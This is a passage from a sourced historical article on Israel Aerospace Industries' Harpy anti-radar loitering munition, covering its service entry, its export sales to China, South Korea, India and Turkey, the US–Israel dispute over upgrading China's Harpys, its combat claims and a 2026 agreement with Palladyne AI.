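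The Israeli account is the best supported of the three, though the evidence for it is only moderate. It fits the dates, and by the mid-1980s IAI had been building both drones and missiles for years. But it depends heavily on the word of IAI, which was selling the weapon, and it does not exclude outside help. A Kentron contribution is plausible but unproved. A contract or a set of ARD-10 drawings held by IAI before 1989 would make the South African account much stronger. The German account would need evidence of a transfer well before DAR was cancelled.

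## Entry into service and the first foreign sales

Harpy probably entered Israeli service in the early 1990s, but none of the published dates comes from a report made at the time. ArmsNet gives 1988, a year before the reported first test, and FORCE also points to the late 1980s. The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* says Israel fielded the weapon "by the 1990s". If development ended only in the early 1990s, as the Taiwanese thesis says, the 1980s dates are wrong.

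An undated Flight International report is the first firm statement that Harpy "is in service in Israel". South Korea, which bought its Harpys in 1997, had already deployed them by the time of that report. Harpy therefore entered Israeli service sometime between its first test in 1989 and around 2000.

Foreign sales narrow the range of possible dates a little. Israeli arms firms liked to export products that Israel's own forces had already bought, which the industry called the "IDF stamp of approval". If IAI sold Harpys to China in 1994, as American sources say, the Israeli air force may well have had them by then. But *Israel's Defense Industry*, a chapter in a 1991 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that budget cuts had often deprived firms of that first domestic sale, so IAI could have found a foreign customer first.

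IAI claims over 40 years of operational experience for Harpy, but that figure may cover the company's drones in general. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* (June 2026) correctly uses "more than 40 years" for all of IAI's work on unmanned aircraft. IAI may instead be counting Harpy's forerunners. According to The War Zone, Israel modified existing drones to attack radars in the years after the 1982 battle, though the article does not identify the drones.

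The unit that flew Harpy is also unknown. Defense Update lists the Israeli Air Force as its operator in Israel and armies as its operators abroad, but does not name a squadron.

### Why IAI needed foreign buyers

By the time Harpy was ready, IAI depended on exports. They made up 60 percent of its sales in 1985 and 75 percent in 1989, when it had a turnover of about $1.25 billion and 16,100 employees.

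According to *Israel's Defense Industry*, the main cause was a shrinking market at home. Israel spent an average of $3.2 billion a year of its own money on defence between 1973 and 1983, and about $2.6 billion a year after that. American military aid added about $1.8 billion a year, but Israel had to spend all except $400 to $450 million of it on American goods. The war in Lebanon and the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987 cost billions more, and the armed forces spent less on new equipment to help pay for them.

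Israel cancelled IAI's Lavi fighter in 1987. IAI, which had political influence, suffered less than private firms because it received the largest share of the aid that Israel could spend at home, first for the Lavi and then for some of the projects that replaced it. But the Defence Ministry did not expect domestic orders to recover. Yitzhak Rabin, the defence minister, told industry heads that "only those who would export would survive".

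David Ivry, who had commanded the air force in Lebanon, was by then the ministry's director general. He warned that the industry had about three years to restructure before its existing orders ran out.

Harpy was easier to export than much of what Israel made. The Arab countries and most of the Islamic world would not buy Israeli weapons, and Washington could block the resale of anything that contained American components. Ecuador ordered eight Israeli Kfir fighters in the 1990s but received only four, because the aircraft had American engines and the United States would not allow more. *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, a register compiled by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the case. Harpy reportedly had no American subsystems, so Washington could not block its sale on those grounds.

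Harpy also fitted the American study's recommendation that Israel stop competing with large foreign companies for the biggest contracts and specialise instead. The suggested specialities included missiles, defence electronics and unmanned aircraft, and Harpy drew on all three.

### Early marketing and the American market

*The Story of Loitering Munitions*, an article on the Israeli security news site iHLS that draws on The National Interest, reports that IAI revealed Harpy to the public in 1990 but does not give a location. Gettinger's database dates the unveiling to 1986. Neither source includes a brochure or an air show report, so how IAI first described the weapon to buyers is unknown.

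In February 2000 Cole reported that the US Air Force had wanted Harpys for the 1999 Kosovo war. He said the obstacle was a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned Harpy as a cruise missile because of its warhead and range. Cole dates the treaty to the early 1980s, but he probably means the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried.

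Harpy would have been a borderline case under the treaty. Cole gives its range as 500 km, exactly the treaty's lower limit, while IAI gives 200 km, which is well outside the ban. Cole cites no source for the air force's request, so it remains unconfirmed.

In 1999, IAI also worked with the American company Raytheon on a weapon called Cutlass. ArmsNet describes it as a sea-launched version of Harpy that would have used Raytheon's sensors to attack a wider range of targets. iHLS gives the same partner and year but treats Cutlass as a separate weapon. A sea-launched version would have avoided the treaty, which covered only missiles launched from land, though neither source gives that as the reason. Launching from a ship was practical, since Defense Update reports that the ordinary Harpy could fly from the decks of assault landing ships.

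The two accounts make it likely that Cutlass existed as a joint project. It is less clear whether the companies ever formally offered it to the US Navy. ArmsNet reports that Cutlass "was evaluated" but does not name the evaluator, and neither account mentions an order.

### The first four buyers

China was probably the first foreign customer, but sources give different dates for the sale. American sources told Flight International that China bought an undisclosed number of Harpys in 1994. DIMSE, an online database of Israeli arms exports, gives 1995. SIPRI lists an order in 1998 with deliveries in 1998 and 1999, and marks the order year as uncertain.

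Shichor, an East Asia specialist at the University of Haifa, writes in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005) that Israel and China negotiated the deal in the mid-1990s and that Israel had sold about 100 Harpys by 1999. The earlier dates could therefore refer to an agreement and SIPRI's to the deliveries. SIPRI counts only 50, so it may have missed part of the sale, or Shichor's figure may be too high.

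If China did not order the Harpy until 1998, the sale is no longer evidence against the German account of the weapon's origin, but the 1989 test and the reported 1990 unveiling still count against it.

SIPRI's register, which runs to 2005, is the main source for the other three buyers. Figures in the table come from it unless another source is named. The last column is the price divided by the number.

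| Buyer | Ordered | Delivered | Number | Price | Price per Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1994 (Flight International), 1995 (DIMSE) or 1998 | 1998–1999 | 50, or about 100 (Shichor) | $55–70 million (Shichor) | $550,000–700,000, if 100 |
| South Korea | 1997 | 1998–2000 | 100 | $50 million (Flight International) or $52 million (Cole) | $500,000–520,000 |
| India | 1997 | 1999–2000 | About 40 | Not known | Not known |
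| Turkey | 1999 | 2001–2004 | 108 | Probably $76 million | About $700,000 |

Turkey ordered exactly enough Harpys for two batteries of 54, and South Korea ordered eight fewer. Turkey seems to have paid at least a third more per weapon, but the totals may include different amounts of launch equipment, training and spare parts, and Turkey may have received a later version. When half the Turkish Harpys had arrived, Egozi, who covered the Israeli arms industry for Flight International, reported that IAI had released no details of their features.

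Repeat orders were harder to win. SIPRI lists no second South Korean order by 2005, despite the talks about one. According to Egozi's *Deal with IAI is jettisoned and Elop reconnaissance pod appears under threat*, Turkey had options for more Harpys and agreed a follow-on deal, then cancelled it. IAI refused to comment. Israeli defence sources complained of a sudden change in trading conditions with Turkey, where several other negotiated deals had also stalled. India may have been the exception, since Egozi mentions a recent Indian deal said to include "advanced versions".

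Known sales to China, South Korea and Turkey total between $181 million and $198 million over roughly a decade, equal to about 15 percent of IAI's turnover in 1989 alone. Harpy was a useful export for IAI, but far too small to replace a fighter programme.

### The dispute over China's Harpys

American officials knew about the Chinese sale in the 1990s. According to Shichor, they were upset when Israel told them about it but did not explicitly object. They took a harder line on the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning system that Israel had also agreed to sell to China. Israel cancelled that sale in July 2000 under American pressure and later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation, several times the value of the Harpy deal.

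The Harpy sale became public in July 2002, when the Washington Times reported that several of the drones had appeared in a Chinese exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In January 2003 Israel suspended talks on new military exports to China. Later that year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts and informed Washington. The Chinese components probably reached Israel in August 2004.

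By December American officials had concluded that IAI was improving the weapons as well as maintaining them. They were particularly worried about sensors that might find a radar after its crew had switched it off. A US congressional commission had already warned that the existing model threatened command centres on Taiwan and American forces in the region. The Pentagon demanded that Israel stop the work and keep the Chinese components.

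Israel argued that the work was part of the original sale, which predated the promises it made to Washington after the Phalcon affair. Sources at the Israeli embassy in Washington said that Israel needed no licence to export its own technology. American officials replied that the upgrade used technology the United States had shared with Israel, according to FlightGlobal.

Israel was defending its right to sell the original Harpy, while the United States objected to what IAI was adding to it. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about who designed the airframe, since a South African contribution would not have given Washington any control over the weapon. It is slight evidence against the idea that IAI reused the Texas Instruments seeker from Dornier's drone, because American officials would have had good reason to mention that.

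Washington also pressured Israel by suspending its participation in the Joint Strike Fighter project, which was developing a new combat aircraft, and by asking for details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China. Haaretz reported both moves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. By late May 2005 the two governments had reached a compromise under which Israel would not carry out the upgrade, according to Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005). A broader understanding on Israeli arms exports followed that summer. An outside expert told the Arms Control Association that its first step would be to end the Harpy deal, with Israel still negotiating compensation for China.

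What happened to the Chinese components is uncertain. Haaretz reported in June 2005 that Israel would not return them, but it was describing a proposed agreement, and the final terms may have been different. DIMSE, citing later work, writes that Israel sent the drones back without the upgrade.

Chinese officials reacted more mildly than they had over the Phalcon. Shichor points out that the upgrade was a small deal and that China still had most, if not all, of its Harpys. He expected Chinese engineers to develop their own version soon, if they had not already. He was probably right, since the Chinese ASN-301 appears to be a copy of the Harpy.

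### Combat claims and the 2026 agreement

IAI later developed two main successors: the Harop, whose camera lets an operator choose targets, and the Harpy NG, a modernised munition that homes in on radars and that StrategyPage dates to early 2016.

These later weapons make IAI's claims about Harpy's combat record harder to assess. The company's 2025 Harpy brochure advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat", but does not name a battle, a user or a target. Azerbaijan's attacks on Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020 are the best-documented combat use of the family, and DIMSE identifies the weapon both times as the Harop. iHLS attributes the 2016 attacks to a "Harpy NG or Harpy 2", but Harpy 2 is another name for the Harop.

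There is less evidence of Israel's own use. iHLS reports that Israeli forces destroyed Syrian air-defence batteries with loitering munitions in 2018 and 2019, but does not identify the model. DIMSE reports no known Israeli combat use of the Harop. The Jerusalem Post also names India as a recent user, but it too refers to IAI's systems as a group. None of these accounts describes an original Harpy destroying a radar in combat. Such an attack may have happened without becoming public, but IAI's advertising is not enough to show that it did.

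In June 2026 IAI tried again to enter the American market by signing an agreement with Palladyne AI, a US defence technology company, covering Harpy, Harop and the smaller Mini Harpy. Palladyne will adapt the weapons to American requirements, make components in the United States, and assemble and market the finished systems. IAI will supply engineering support and key subsystems. The Jerusalem Post reported the agreement without mentioning a Pentagon order.

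The treaty that Cole described is no longer an obstacle, because the United States withdrew from it in 2019. Price may still be an obstacle. Ben Wolff, Palladyne's chief executive, contrasted the Israeli weapons with Iran's Shahed and conceded that the Israeli ones were "not the cheapest throw-away drones". Harpys built under the agreement would also contain American components, so the US government would have a say in any later sale to another country.
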